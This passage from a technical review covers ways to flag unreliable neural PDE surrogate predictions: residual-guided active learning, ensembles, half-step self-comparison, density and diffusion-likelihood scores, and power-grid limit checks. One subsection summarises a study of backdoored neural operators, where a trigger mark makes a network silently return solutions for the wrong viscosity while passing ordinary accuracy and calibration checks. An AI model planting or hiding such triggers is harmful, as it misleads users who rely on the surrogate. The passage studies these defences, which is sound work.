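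Keeping the old threshold would be more informative. If the residuals had grown in proportion to the errors, most of the new predictions would have exceeded it, and the jump in the deferral rate would have warned the user. Losing the guarantee under shift is therefore useful for fallback, as long as the residual grows with the error.

### Choosing new training cases by their residual

When the solver recomputes rejected cases, its answers can also improve the network. Polanska, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning*, tested whether the residual picks useful training cases. Their program runs the network on a pool of candidate inputs, averages the size of each prediction's residual over space and time, and sends the candidates with high residuals to the solver. It can also add randomness to the ranking to vary the chosen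 cases. The network then trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

Raw residuals are not comparable between candidates with different physical parameters, such as viscosity. The program therefore divides each candidate's residual by the residual floor of the training case with the closest parameters, which is the residual of the solver's own solution for that case.

The team tested the method on the one-dimensional Burgers' equation and two-dimensional compressible flow, with five random starting points each. For the same number of solver runs, its networks had consistently lower errors than networks trained on randomly chosen cases. It did about as well as LCMD, the best method in an earlier benchmark. LCMD spreads its choices over clusters of candidates. The residual is thus a useful guide, but it had no clear advantage over a method that doesn't use the equations. The viscosities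 varied by a factor of 10 in each test, and the team expects difficulties over wider ranges, where good reference solutions are scarcer.

Cases chosen in this way should not go into the calibration set. They have unusually large residuals by design, so they are not exchangeable with ordinary new cases and would make the threshold too high. Calibration cases should be chosen at random, and the program must recompute the threshold after each round of training because the network has changed.

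### Networks trained on tampered data

All of these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. Liu and Liang (2026), in *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators*, studied what happens when someone alters the stored simulations by adding a small mark to some inputs and pairing them with correct solutions for the wrong physical parameter. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries the mark, it returns a smooth and realistic solution for, say, a much higher viscosity than the user specified.

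In a two-dimensional flow, a tampered Fourier neural operator had an error of 1.9 percent on ordinary inputs, so it would have passed a standard accuracy test. On marked inputs, its output was closer to the solution for the wrong viscosity than to the correct solution in every test case. It differed from the wrong solution by about 4 percent and from the correct one by 26 percent. For Burgers' equation, these differences were about 1 and 76 percent.

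Liu and Liang compared these outputs only with the two known solutions and did not test whether a residual check, an ensemble or any other uncertainty method would flag them. A check that accepted a match with either solution would pass most of the outputs, while a check against the intended solution flagged all six networks examined. The second check requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be run in normal use. Liu and Liang expect that checking each sample against its intended parameter, or keeping signed records of which parameter produced which solution, would catch the tampering.

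A residual check should in principle help if it uses the viscosity that the user requested, because a solution for another viscosity violates the equation with the requested one. But the networks in this study return only the final state of the flow, and computing the residual also requires that state's rate of change. Conformal calibration on true errors would give no protection if the held-out cases came from the same altered archive, because the stored answers to marked inputs would be wrong in the same way as the network's, and the errors would look small.

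## Fluid and collision models: comparing networks with one another and with themselves

A user who lacks the governing equations can still detect some errors by comparing predictions with each other. If two networks predict 8 and 12 degrees for the same point, at least one is wrong by 2 degrees or more. If both predict 12, the true value could still be 20, so agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

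An ensemble makes this comparison with several networks. The developer trains the same design several times, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order each time. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction and their spread as the warning signal. For any set of predictions,

average squared error of the networks = squared error of their average + variance among them

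The spread measures only the last term. An error that all the networks share goes into the squared error of the average and leaves the spread unchanged. Suppose the true value is 10:

| Three predictions | Average | Error of the average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 12 | 2 | 0.08 |

A fallback rule based on spread would send the first case to the solver and accept the second. The rule works only if the shared errors tend to be large where the spread is large.

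### Shared mistakes and the cost of an ensemble

Networks trained on the same data often share mistakes. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) reports that networks for the energy between atoms all erred in much the same way outside the training data, and that mixing different designs reduced the problem. *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) studies a device that breaks a liquid into tiny droplets, and in one test case the error was 16.6 percent although the networks largely agreed. Disagreement between the networks also doesn't reflect any error in the simulations they all learned from.

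Figures in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* allow a rough estimate of how much error networks share. The NVIDIA team trained five networks to predict the pressure on cars with sloping rear ends. On new cars of this type, the first network had an error of 23.1 percent and the average of all five had an error of 20.8 percent. If the first network is typical, about 81 percent of its squared error was shared. On estate cars, which were absent from the training data, the errors were 30.4 and 28.0 percent, and the shared part was about 85 percent. The same calculation implies that the spread of the networks' predictions was about 18 percent larger on estate cars, while the error of the average was 35 percent larger.

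Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, trained about 46,000 neural operators to find out what makes networks differ. The random starting weights often accounted for the largest part of the variation in error. But an ensemble that varies only these weights can understate the uncertainty, because a different sample of training data would also have produced different networks. Some ensembles described a network's average error well but gave unreliable estimates for individual inputs, and a fallback rule depends on those individual estimates.

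An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and running time of one. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Fewer networks may be enough for some purposes. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) used disagreement between networks to choose new training simulations, and going from two networks to five lowered the final errors by less than one standard deviation. Another option is to add an uncertainty estimate to a single trained network. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) does this and reports uncertainty maps as good as an ensemble's on five benchmarks, in a fraction of the training time, although the ensemble's predictions were more accurate.

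A better detector does not necessarily make fallback worthwhile. In the star simulation, Thümmler and Kuroda also tried a gate based on ensemble disagreement. It separated drifted states from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for a gate based on distance from the training data, and the run lasted 1,365 steps instead of 1,038. But the ensemble gate still sent 94 percent of cells to the solver, so the simulation was no faster.

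### Warning signals just outside the training range

Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, tested whether warning signals for neural operators still work when conditions change. In their simplest problem, one-dimensional heat conduction, a Fourier neural operator learned to predict the temperature from the diffusivity, which measures how fast heat spreads. The 400 training examples had diffusivities between 1 and 5.

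The team scored each signal with a measure called n-MeRCI. It first multiplies all the uncertainties by one constant, so that 95 percent of the errors are smaller than their rescaled uncertainty. Then

score = (average rescaled uncertainty − average error) / (largest error − average error)

The score is 0 if the uncertainty is exactly proportional to the error, and about 1 or higher if the two are unrelated. The table gives the scores for three ranges of diffusivity.

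| Method | Source of the uncertainty | 1 to 5 (familiar) | 5 to 6 | 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10 separately trained networks | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DiverseNO | 10 output layers on one network | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian | Random changes to the last layer's weights | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Dropout | Units switched off at random | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Variance output | The network predicts its own variance | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.70 |

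All five signals worked on familiar cases, but three became almost useless just past the edge of the training range. Differences in prediction accuracy don't explain this, because the Bayesian network and the ensemble had nearly the same squared error between 5 and 6.

Mouli and colleagues attribute the difference to the many networks that can match 400 training examples almost perfectly but disagree on other inputs. Separate training runs produce different networks of this kind, while the Bayesian and dropout methods only vary one network slightly. The team also compared the ten networks layer by layer and found that the networks' internal values differed for every input. The last layer removed these differences only for familiar inputs.

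The ensemble did worse on problems with jumps. In the Stefan problem, where a sharp front moves through the material, its scores outside the training range were between 0.07 and 0.37. For a jump travelling at constant speed, its scores were between 0.17 and 0.45. At the highest speeds, the variance-output network scored slightly better than the ensemble.

The score also does not depend on the absolute size of the uncertainty. In the heat problem, the team measured the gap between the share of true values inside each range and the share it should contain, where 0 is perfect. For the ensemble, the gap rose from 0.13 on familiar cases to 0.37 between 5 and 6, about the same as the Bayesian network's 0.38. The ensemble could still rank errors there, but a threshold set on familiar cases might not have suited the new ones.

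### Ten output layers on one network

DiverseNO is the team's cheaper substitute for an ensemble. It is a single network with ten output layers, called heads, and the heads share all the earlier layers. Left alone, the heads would learn nearly the same function, so the training objective rewards differences between them:

objective = average error of the heads − *λ* × average squared distance between the heads' weights

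A developer who chose *λ* by accuracy on familiar cases would set it to zero, because diversity does not improve accuracy there. Mouli and colleagues therefore took the largest *λ* that kept the error on familiar held-out cases within 10 percent of the lowest error. Without the diversity reward, the signal was much worse than the ensemble's.

With it, DiverseNO's scores were about as good as the ensemble's and 2 to 70 times better than those of the other three methods on heat conduction and two harder equations. For the same number of arithmetic operations, its squared error was 49 to 80 percent lower than the ensemble's, because the ensemble has to divide those operations among ten separate networks. A mistake in the shared layers reaches all ten heads, so the heads lack some of the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

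The team used the uncertainty to correct predictions instead of rejecting them. Their program adjusts each prediction to conserve a total, such as heat or mass, and makes the largest changes where the uncertainty is highest. In the heat problem, this reduced DiverseNO's squared error by a factor of up to 1.4. On one of the harder equations, the same correction raised the variance-output network's error by 1,300 percent because the uncertainty was highest in the wrong places.

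### Molecular simulations inside a fluid flow

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared such signals on a surrogate for a simulation that tracks individual molecules in a small box. An ordinary solver computes the rest of the flow. In the surrogate, an autoencoder compresses the velocities in the box to a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next list. The training data came from the swirling wake behind a cylinder.

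The team tested an ensemble of six and several alternatives. A Gaussian process gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training examples, measured here on the compressed lists. Evidential learning trains one network to output both a prediction and its uncertainty. The AUROC in the next table measures how well each signal separates unfamiliar flows from familiar ones, whether or not the surrogate predicted them correctly.

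| Part tested | Method | Weaker swirls downstream | Steady flow between plates | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Ensemble | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder | Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder | Evidential learning | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Both networks | Ensemble | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Both networks | Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both networks | Evidential learning | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

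The ensemble's performance fell almost to chance when the second network was added. Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the output of one autoencoder, then combined them with other autoencoders. Each autoencoder compresses the flow differently, so most of the recurrent networks received inputs in an encoding they had not been trained on. The members therefore disagreed for a reason unrelated to the flow. Training each pair together would probably fix this, but the team did not test it.

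The Gaussian process's perfect scores are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose its settings to separate these same kinds of flow. It also scored the steady flow between plates as more unusual than random numbers. That flow is simple, and Ebert and colleagues warn that a Gaussian process may flag cases the surrogate handles well. In a system with solver fallback, each such flag would trigger an unnecessary solver call.

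### Comparing one step with two half steps

A single network can also be compared with itself, an idea that comes from numerical solvers that adjust their step size automatically. Such a solver computes a step once in full and once as two half steps, and shortens the step if the answers differ too much.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and decays at a rate equal to its own value. The simplest formula estimates the change over a step by multiplying the rate at the start by the step length. One step of 0.2 gives 0.8, and two steps of 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Halving a step cuts its error to about a quarter, so the two half steps together have about half the error of the full step. The difference between the two results, 0.01, is therefore about half the full step's error, which puts that error at about 0.02. The true value is 0.8187, so the actual error is 0.0187.

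Lakshmanan and Chopra applied the comparison to a network that takes the current state and a time *T* and predicts the state at *T* in one pass:

signal = size of (prediction for *T* in one pass − prediction for *T* in two passes of *T*/2)

Computing the signal takes two extra passes through the network and doesn't require equations, a second network or solver answers. The signal has no counterpart to the solver's factor of two, because no known rule relates a network's error to the length of its step. The network's error only gives an upper bound on the signal. Suppose the error is at most *ε* for both *T* and *T*/2, and the true system enlarges a difference between two states by at most a factor *L* over *T*/2. The single pass is then wrong by at most *ε*. In the two-pass route, the first error grows to at most *Lε* and the second pass adds at most another *ε*, so the signal can't exceed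 (2 + *L*) × *ε*.

With *L* = 2, a signal of 0.4 means that the network has an error of at least 0.1 somewhere along the two routes. A signal of zero does not show that the error is small, because a network that returns its input unchanged always has a signal of zero. Lakshmanan and Chopra confirmed that networks trained only on the difference between the two routes end up this way. The difference shrank about a millionfold in 20 passes through the data, while the error against the solver did not improve.

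They therefore trained the network on solver answers for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead. Each time is double the one before, so the network has always been trained on the half step too. Comparing the two routes would be meaningless for a network trained only on 64 steps, because it has never learned to predict 32. Such networks were also less accurate at 64 steps, with squared errors 1.7 times as high for a gas and 6 times as high for a bouncing ball.

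### Results on three systems

The three test systems were waves in a chemical reaction, a compressible gas with shocks, and a ball bouncing in a box. Lakshmanan and Chopra tested each at six prediction times under familiar conditions, conditions somewhat outside the training range, and conditions far outside it, for a total of 54 settings. In each setting, they counted the quarter of predictions with the largest errors as bad. The median AUROC was 0.76, and only one setting had an AUROC below 0.5.

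These figures come from one trained network per system. When the team repeated the test with three training runs, some results changed considerably. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six prediction times.

| System | Familiar, one run | Far outside, one run | Familiar, mean of three | Far outside, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical waves | 0.70–0.77 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.73 |
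| Gas with shocks | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.75–0.90 | 0.44–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.43–0.77 |

The repeat did not reproduce the near-perfect result for the gas far outside the training range, although the paper says that the two sets of figures agree. The median over all 54 settings hardly changed, at about 0.75.

The failure on the ball recurred, but at 32 steps ahead instead of 16. The ball kept 70 to 95 percent of its speed when it hit a wall in training, but only 30 to 50 percent far outside the training range. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute the errors to miscounted wall collisions, which do not depend on the length of the step. The network's input includes the ball's position, velocity and spin, but not how bouncy the walls are, so both routes probably assume walls like those in training and reach the same wrong position.

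For the chemical waves, the signal was only moderately good at ranking cases by error because the network was almost equally accurate on all of them.

At the three longest prediction times under familiar conditions, the half-step signal had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for a learned error predictor and 0.77 for an ensemble of three. With the three-run figures, the half-step mean falls to 0.77, so it is fair to conclude that the signal matches a small ensemble with a third of the training.

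Other comparisons of a network with itself can be misleading. When Lakshmanan and Chopra added small random changes to the input and measured how much the output varied, the AUROC for the gas was between 0.09 and 0.38, so larger variation tended to go with smaller errors. Comparing the solver's results at full and half steps gave an AUROC close to chance for the network's errors from 4 steps ahead, because this comparison measures the solver's errors, not the network's.

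For the ball, a physical check based on the change in total energy between input and prediction had a mean AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the half-step signal. The check is imperfect because the ball loses energy at every bounce.

### Handing over the worst quarter

To decide when to fall back on the solver, the program averages the signal over the whole field and compares the average with a threshold from held-out simulations. By default, the threshold sends a quarter of the cases to the solver. The program hands over complete simulations because a solver needs the values in neighbouring cells and could not easily take over one patch of a field.

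At 64 steps ahead under familiar conditions, this roughly halved the average error and left a speed-up of about 3. The next table shows how much other deferral rates reduced the error over all three sets of conditions, and the maximum speed-up each rate allows.

| Deferral rate | Random choice | Chemical waves | Gas with shocks | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20–26% | 33–40% | 10 |
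| 25% | 25% | 46–53% | 52–63% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 75–87% | 73–86% | 2 |

The signal's advantage over random choice is largest when the program defers few cases. Deferring 10 percent of cases gave two to four times the reduction expected from random choice, while deferring 50 percent gave less than twice the reduction expected from random choice.

At the default rate, fallback beat random choice in all 54 settings. Its advantage was less than 10 percentage points in five of them, all for the ball outside its training range. The ball is also a poor candidate for a surrogate, because its solver takes less than a millisecond per step and a single network prediction saves no time.

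## Scoring how familiar an input and its prediction are

Disagreement between networks is an indirect sign that a case is unlike the training data. A program can also compare the case with stored training data directly and score their similarity. This score needs no governing equations, and if it uses only the input, the program can compute it before running the surrogate.

### Distance and density scores

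When the input is a few physical parameters, the user can check whether the new values lie among the training values. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) counts a case as extrapolation if its parameters fall outside the convex hull of the training parameters, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. This test is useless for whole fields. The hull of a thousand stored fields of 16,384 values each covers only a thin slice of the space of possible fields, so almost every new field lies outside it.

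The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input *x* is from the average of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

distance² = (*x* − average)ᵀ × covariance⁻¹ × (*x* − average)

Suppose the temperatures at two heights each have a standard deviation of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.9. A column that is 1 degree above the mean at both heights has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. A column that is 1 degree above the mean at one height and 1 degree below it at the other has a distance of 4.5, because the data rarely vary in that way.

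This distance treats the data as a single cloud. The one-class support vector machine in the climate models avoids this by comparing a column with individual stored columns. A density score also avoids this, by fitting a probability distribution *p*(*x*) to the training inputs and flagging inputs where *p*(*x*) is low.

A density depends on the units and scale of the input. Suppose daily rainfall *x*, in millimetres, has the density e^(−*x*). Then 0.1 mm has a density of 0.90 and 1 mm has 0.37, so 1 mm counts as more unusual. If the program stores the natural logarithm of rainfall instead, the same two amounts of rain have densities of 0.09 and 0.37, so 0.1 mm counts as more unusual.

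In high dimensions, the point of highest density may also be unlike any of the data. If a field has 16,384 independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a field of zeros has the highest density. Yet almost every field in the data has a Euclidean norm close to 128, the square root of 16,384.

### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

As the weather records and the star simulation showed, a familiarity score can flag inputs that the model handles well and pass inputs that the model gets wrong.

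*Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) trained several networks on the Gray–Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals that form spots and stripes. The training runs started from randomly disturbed states and the test runs from lines and blobs, which look very different. One network, me-UNet, lost relatively little accuracy, while the predictions of several others quickly diverged from the true solution. A score based on the input alone is the same for all of these networks, so it can't distinguish me-UNet from the ones that diverged.

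In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) trained a network on 18,000 simulated fluid flows that started from sums of sine waves, random vortices or shear layers, where two streams slide past each other. They then estimated the density of the inputs. The sine-wave flows had the highest density, but the network made large errors on them because they are so chaotic that learning them takes many more simulations. The same network was accurate on two kinds of starting flow that it had never trained on.

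### The argument of Li and colleagues

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such errors are built into most detectors for image classifiers. Their argument has five steps:

1. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier learns only the features that help to separate its own categories.
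3. A foreign input can therefore have familiar features, and distance measured in those features will not reveal it.
4. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its own labels is correct. Ambiguous familiar pictures raise it, and foreign pictures may not.
5. Larger models, ensembles and more data do not remove these faults, because they leave the question the same.

For the third step, the team trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. With larger networks, the team trained a simple classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups, although it had seen unfamiliar pictures that a real detector would not have in advance.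 Restricting the distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar pictures were worse for other sets.

In the fourth step, the team looked at ImageNet pictures that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Uncertainty separated these familiar pictures from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On average over 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60 percent of foreign ones.

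The argument against ensembles in the fifth step is that they represent uncertainty that comes from having too little data. This uncertainty would vanish with unlimited familiar data, but foreign inputs would still exist.

Li and colleagues also reject density scores. The probability that an input is foreign depends on its density among foreign inputs divided by its density among familiar ones, and a density score measures only the latter. Suppose familiar readings have a mean of 0 and foreign ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density score treats readings of 3 and −3 alike because they are equally rare among familiar readings. But a reading of 3 is about 55 times as common among foreign readings as among familiar ones, while a reading of −3 is about 3,000 times less common.

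### How far the argument applies to physical fields

The user of a surrogate has a different aim from the one in the first step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions, not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, a high warning signal on a familiar case is not in itself a fault, and a good signal would have flagged the sine-wave flows even though they were familiar.

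Ambiguity also matters less. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) notes that solvers are effectively deterministic, so the uncertainty in a surrogate comes mostly from limited data and imperfect training. Ambiguity matters more when the input leaves out something important, such as the wind in a humidity forecast.

The point about ensembles is weaker for surrogates. Li and colleagues illustrated it with a network that had fixed features and varied only in its last layer. In the heat problem of Mouli and colleagues, a method of this type failed just outside the training range, but separately trained networks did not. However, that problem had only 400 training examples, which is far from the limit of unlimited data.

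The point about features also applies fully to surrogates. A surrogate's features contain the information that was useful for predicting the training simulations. If a property of the system never varied in those simulations, the features may not capture it, and then no distance measured in feature space can show that it has changed. This is arguably worse than for image classifiers, because the new physical case has a correct solution that the network misses, whereas a dog has no correct label among aeroplane, cat and truck. The objections to density do not involve labels, so they apply to physical fields without modification.

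### How a diffusion model gives a likelihood

Raonic and colleagues also base their score on a density, but they use a diffusion model to score the input and the surrogate's prediction together.

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise of varying strength to stored examples and trains a network to remove it. The difference between the cleaned and the noisy version, divided by the variance of the noise, estimates the direction in which the density rises fastest, which is called the score function. These directions define a smooth, reversible path from any example to pure noise. The density of pure noise has a simple formula, so the program only has to track how much the path stretches the space around the example:

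log density of the example = log density of its noise endpoint + total log stretch along the path

Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise widens the standard deviation to 10. The path multiplies every number by 10, so 0.5 moves to 5. The density at 5 in the wide distribution is 0.035. Multiplying by the stretch factor of 10 gives 0.35, which is the correct density at 0.5 in the original data.

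Computing the stretch exactly for a whole field would take too long, so the program estimates it from random test fields. Raonic and colleagues also cover the whole path in a single step, using four network evaluations. The result is best read as a rough score, not an accurate probability.

### Adding the prediction to the score

The diffusion model trains on pairs, each consisting of an input and the solver's answer. For a new case, the program runs the surrogate and computes the likelihood of the input paired with the surrogate's prediction. This joint likelihood has two parts:

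log *p*(input, prediction) = log *p*(input) + log *p*(prediction, given the input)

The first part is the density score described earlier. The second part depends on the task, because the same input can be easy to answer in one problem and hard in another.

Raonic and colleagues illustrate this with a function that varies slowly for negative *x* and oscillates very fast for positive *x*. They drew training points evenly from both sides, so *p*(*x*) is the same everywhere. A small network fitted the slow side well and returned roughly the average on the fast side. The diffusion model placed its density in a narrow band around the slow curve but spread it over the whole range of heights on the fast side, so the joint likelihood is much lower there.

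A deterministic solver gives only one answer per input, so the true density is infinite at that answer and zero everywhere else. The second part is finite only because the diffusion model blurs the relation between input and answer, and it blurs more where the answer is hard to learn. The score therefore falls when the prediction is far from plausible answers or when the case is difficult.

To set the threshold, the program computes the score for 32 cases from the training distribution and takes the median minus 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of familiar cases fall below the threshold and go to the solver. On a wave equation, moving the threshold from 2 standard deviations below the median to 1 cut accepted bad predictions from 6.9 to 1.9 percent of all cases, but raised false alarms from 6.6 to 15.4 percent.

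The threshold applies to one surrogate only. One of the team's networks had higher likelihoods than two others but also larger errors, so the likelihoods can't be used to choose between networks.

### Results on equations, humidity and tumours

Raonic and colleagues counted a prediction as bad if its error exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on the threshold cases, or the 90th for tumours. They compared the joint likelihood with four other scores from the same diffusion model, which measure properties such as the curvature of the path to noise. The table shows how often each rule correctly accepted or rejected a prediction, and the share of bad predictions that the joint likelihood accepted, calculated from the paper's error rates.

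| Test | Accuracy, joint likelihood | AUROC, joint likelihood | Bad predictions accepted | Accuracy, best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 86% | 0.94 | 13% | 89% |
| Fluid flow, one kind in training | 99% | 1.00 | 0.2% | 99% |
| Fluid flow, three kinds in training | 95% | 0.99 | 2% | 79% |
| Humidity | 96% | 0.99 | 5% | 99% |
| Brain tumours | 74% | 0.81 | 25% | 79% |

The joint likelihood has the highest average accuracy, but only because of the flow test with three kinds in training. On the wave equation, humidity and tumours, at least one of the simpler scores was more accurate. But the joint likelihood accepted the smallest share of bad predictions in every test except humidity. Including the prediction in the score seems to matter more than the exact formula. On that flow test, the likelihood of the input alone was right in 40 percent of cases and accepted about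 half of the bad predictions. The other input-only scores accepted almost all of them.

That test also depended on how the team set the threshold. They used only vortex and shear-layer flows, leaving out the sine-wave flows the network had also trained on. Including those would have lowered the median and widened the spread, and the rule would probably have accepted many of the sine-wave predictions it was meant to reject. To set the threshold this way, a user has to know which training data the surrogate has failed to learn.

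For humidity, the network trained on South American maps from MERRA-2, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on satellite data, and forecast 12 hours ahead. The diffusion model flagged every map from Africa and Asia and most from Australia and Oceania, where the forecasts were worse. The flags are useful, but a rule that checked only the region would have made nearly the same decisions.

The paper describes the correlation between score and error as very strong, but shows it only in plots and gives no coefficient. It also fits a curve that turns the score into an error estimate:

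estimated error = *a* × e^(−*b* × score) + *c*

The curve estimated an error of 0.21 ± 0.02 for one wave prediction, where the true error was 0.227, and 0.10 ± 0.02 for another, where the true error was 0.097. Fitting the curve requires about 64 solver answers from the new conditions, and the ± margin covers only three quarters of the cases used for fitting.

Computing the score with 32 random test fields took 0.21 seconds per case on one graphics card. Using two fields took 0.02 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the computation goes into training the diffusion model, which for the wave equation is about as large as the surrogate. On that equation, the score had an AUROC of 0.96 for a surrogate trained with dropout. Uncertainty from dropout reached 0.64 at best, and a refined version called Rate-In reached 0.82. The paper does not compare the score with an equation residual or with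 an ensemble of separately trained networks, which was the strongest signal in the heat problem.

In the tumour test, a network marked tumours on brain scans. It had trained on one type of scan of aggressive tumours, and the test also included a second type of scan, less aggressive tumours and side views. The rule flagged 74 percent of the complete failures, such as missed tumours. Raising the threshold to the median increased this to 83 percent but lowered the overall accuracy from 74 to 66 percent. At either threshold, the rule would miss too many failures for the accepted scans to go unchecked.

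### Likely pairs and correct pairs

Raonic and colleagues call the score a certificate, and motivate it with a bound:

log error ≤ *α* × log *ε* − log *p*(input, prediction) + a small term

Here *ε* is the surrogate's average error on familiar cases and *α* is between 0 and 1. A high likelihood would then imply a small error, but the error could be large or small when the likelihood is low.

The derivation gives little support for this relation. It starts from the fact that few errors can be far above the average. If the average error is 0.01, at most a tenth of cases can have an error above 0.1. The other cases already satisfy the limit of 0.1. The proof then divides this limit by a density assumed to be at most 1, which only loosens it. This step fails in the wave test, where the densities were far above 1. The argument also covers only cases from the training distribution. The team describes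 the relation as heuristic, so the case for the score rests on the experiments.

Those experiments changed the starting conditions, the region or the type of scan, but never the equation. In the wave test the wave speed was always 0.1, and in the fluid tests the viscosity was fixed. Viscosity is not part of the surrogate's input, so if a user applies the surrogate to a fluid with a different viscosity, it returns the answer for the old one. The input and the prediction then form exactly the kind of pair that the diffusion model trained on, so the likelihood would be high even though the prediction is wrong. The bouncing ball of Lakshmanan and Chopra has the same problem, because its input does not include how bouncy the walls are. As with the tampered networks, a residual computed with the right viscosity could in principle catch the error in the fluid.

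*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) uses another way to make a score depend on the task. It combines the shift in the inputs with the sensitivity of the network's output to each part of the input, so a shift in directions that don't affect the output doesn't change the average score. Kozyra and Reinert tested it on artificial data and images. For a surrogate, this score would remove some false alarms, but it would also miss changes that affect the true solution if the network has wrongly learned to ignore them.

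The diffusion model is also learned, with the same training regime as the surrogate, and nothing in its training determines the density it assigns far from the data. Simple inputs are a known weakness. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting pictures of textures as out-of-distribution, and often reconstructed them accurately from noisy versions although it had never trained on them. In the tumour test, the diffusion model trained on scans with random noise in the background. When the team left out this noise as an experiment, the model often gave the highest likelihoods to predictions with no tumour, even where there was one, because most of every training mask is empty. The team could add the noise only because they knew which pixels were background, a distinction that physical fields don't have.

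*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a diffusion model fitted to structures of small molecules bound to proteins. The model was tested on nine data sets, seven of them made up of protein families kept out of training. Its likelihoods ranked eight of the nine as expected. They also correlated with the errors of a separate network that predicts how strongly the molecules bind, so a score based only on the input is sometimes useful. But the model rated one unfamiliar family with simple interactions as familiar. Adding 18 measurements of the path from structure to noise, such as how direct it is, corrected this.

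A smooth, nearly featureless flow field might likewise get a misleadingly good joint score, and surrogates tend to err by smoothing. The joint score did flag the network's poor predictions on the sine-wave flows, which is somewhat reassuring, but the diffusion model had trained on flows of that kind. For conditions that neither model has seen, a user can check the score only against solver results.

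## Power grids: checking a predicted dispatch against operating limits

Engineers know the equations that govern a power grid and its operating limits, so a program can test a predicted dispatch directly, no matter how much the input differs from the training data.

In a grid model, generators, loads and lines connect at points called buses. Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing the generator settings, called the dispatch, that meet demand at the lowest cost while staying within limits on each generator's output, the voltage at each bus and the power carried by each line. The full version, AC optimal power flow, also includes reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and loads and helps maintain the voltage.

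Suppose a town needs 100 MW. Generator A produces power for $20 per MWh, but the line from A to the town can carry only 60 MW. Generator B is in the town and costs $50 per MWh.

| Output of A and B (MW) | Cost per hour | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 (the cheapest allowed) | $3,200 | At its limit |
| 62 and 38 | $3,140 | Overloaded by 2 MW |
| 50 and 50 | $3,500 | Within its limit |

A prediction of 62 and 38 is 2 MW away from the best dispatch but overloads the line, while a prediction of 50 and 50 is 10 MW away and breaks no limit. The cheapest dispatch usually pushes some line or generator to its limit, so a small error can easily exceed that limit. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *ML-OPF-Bench* that a simple linear model's average cost on a 300-bus grid was within 0.003 percent of the solver's, although its dispatches violated network limits.

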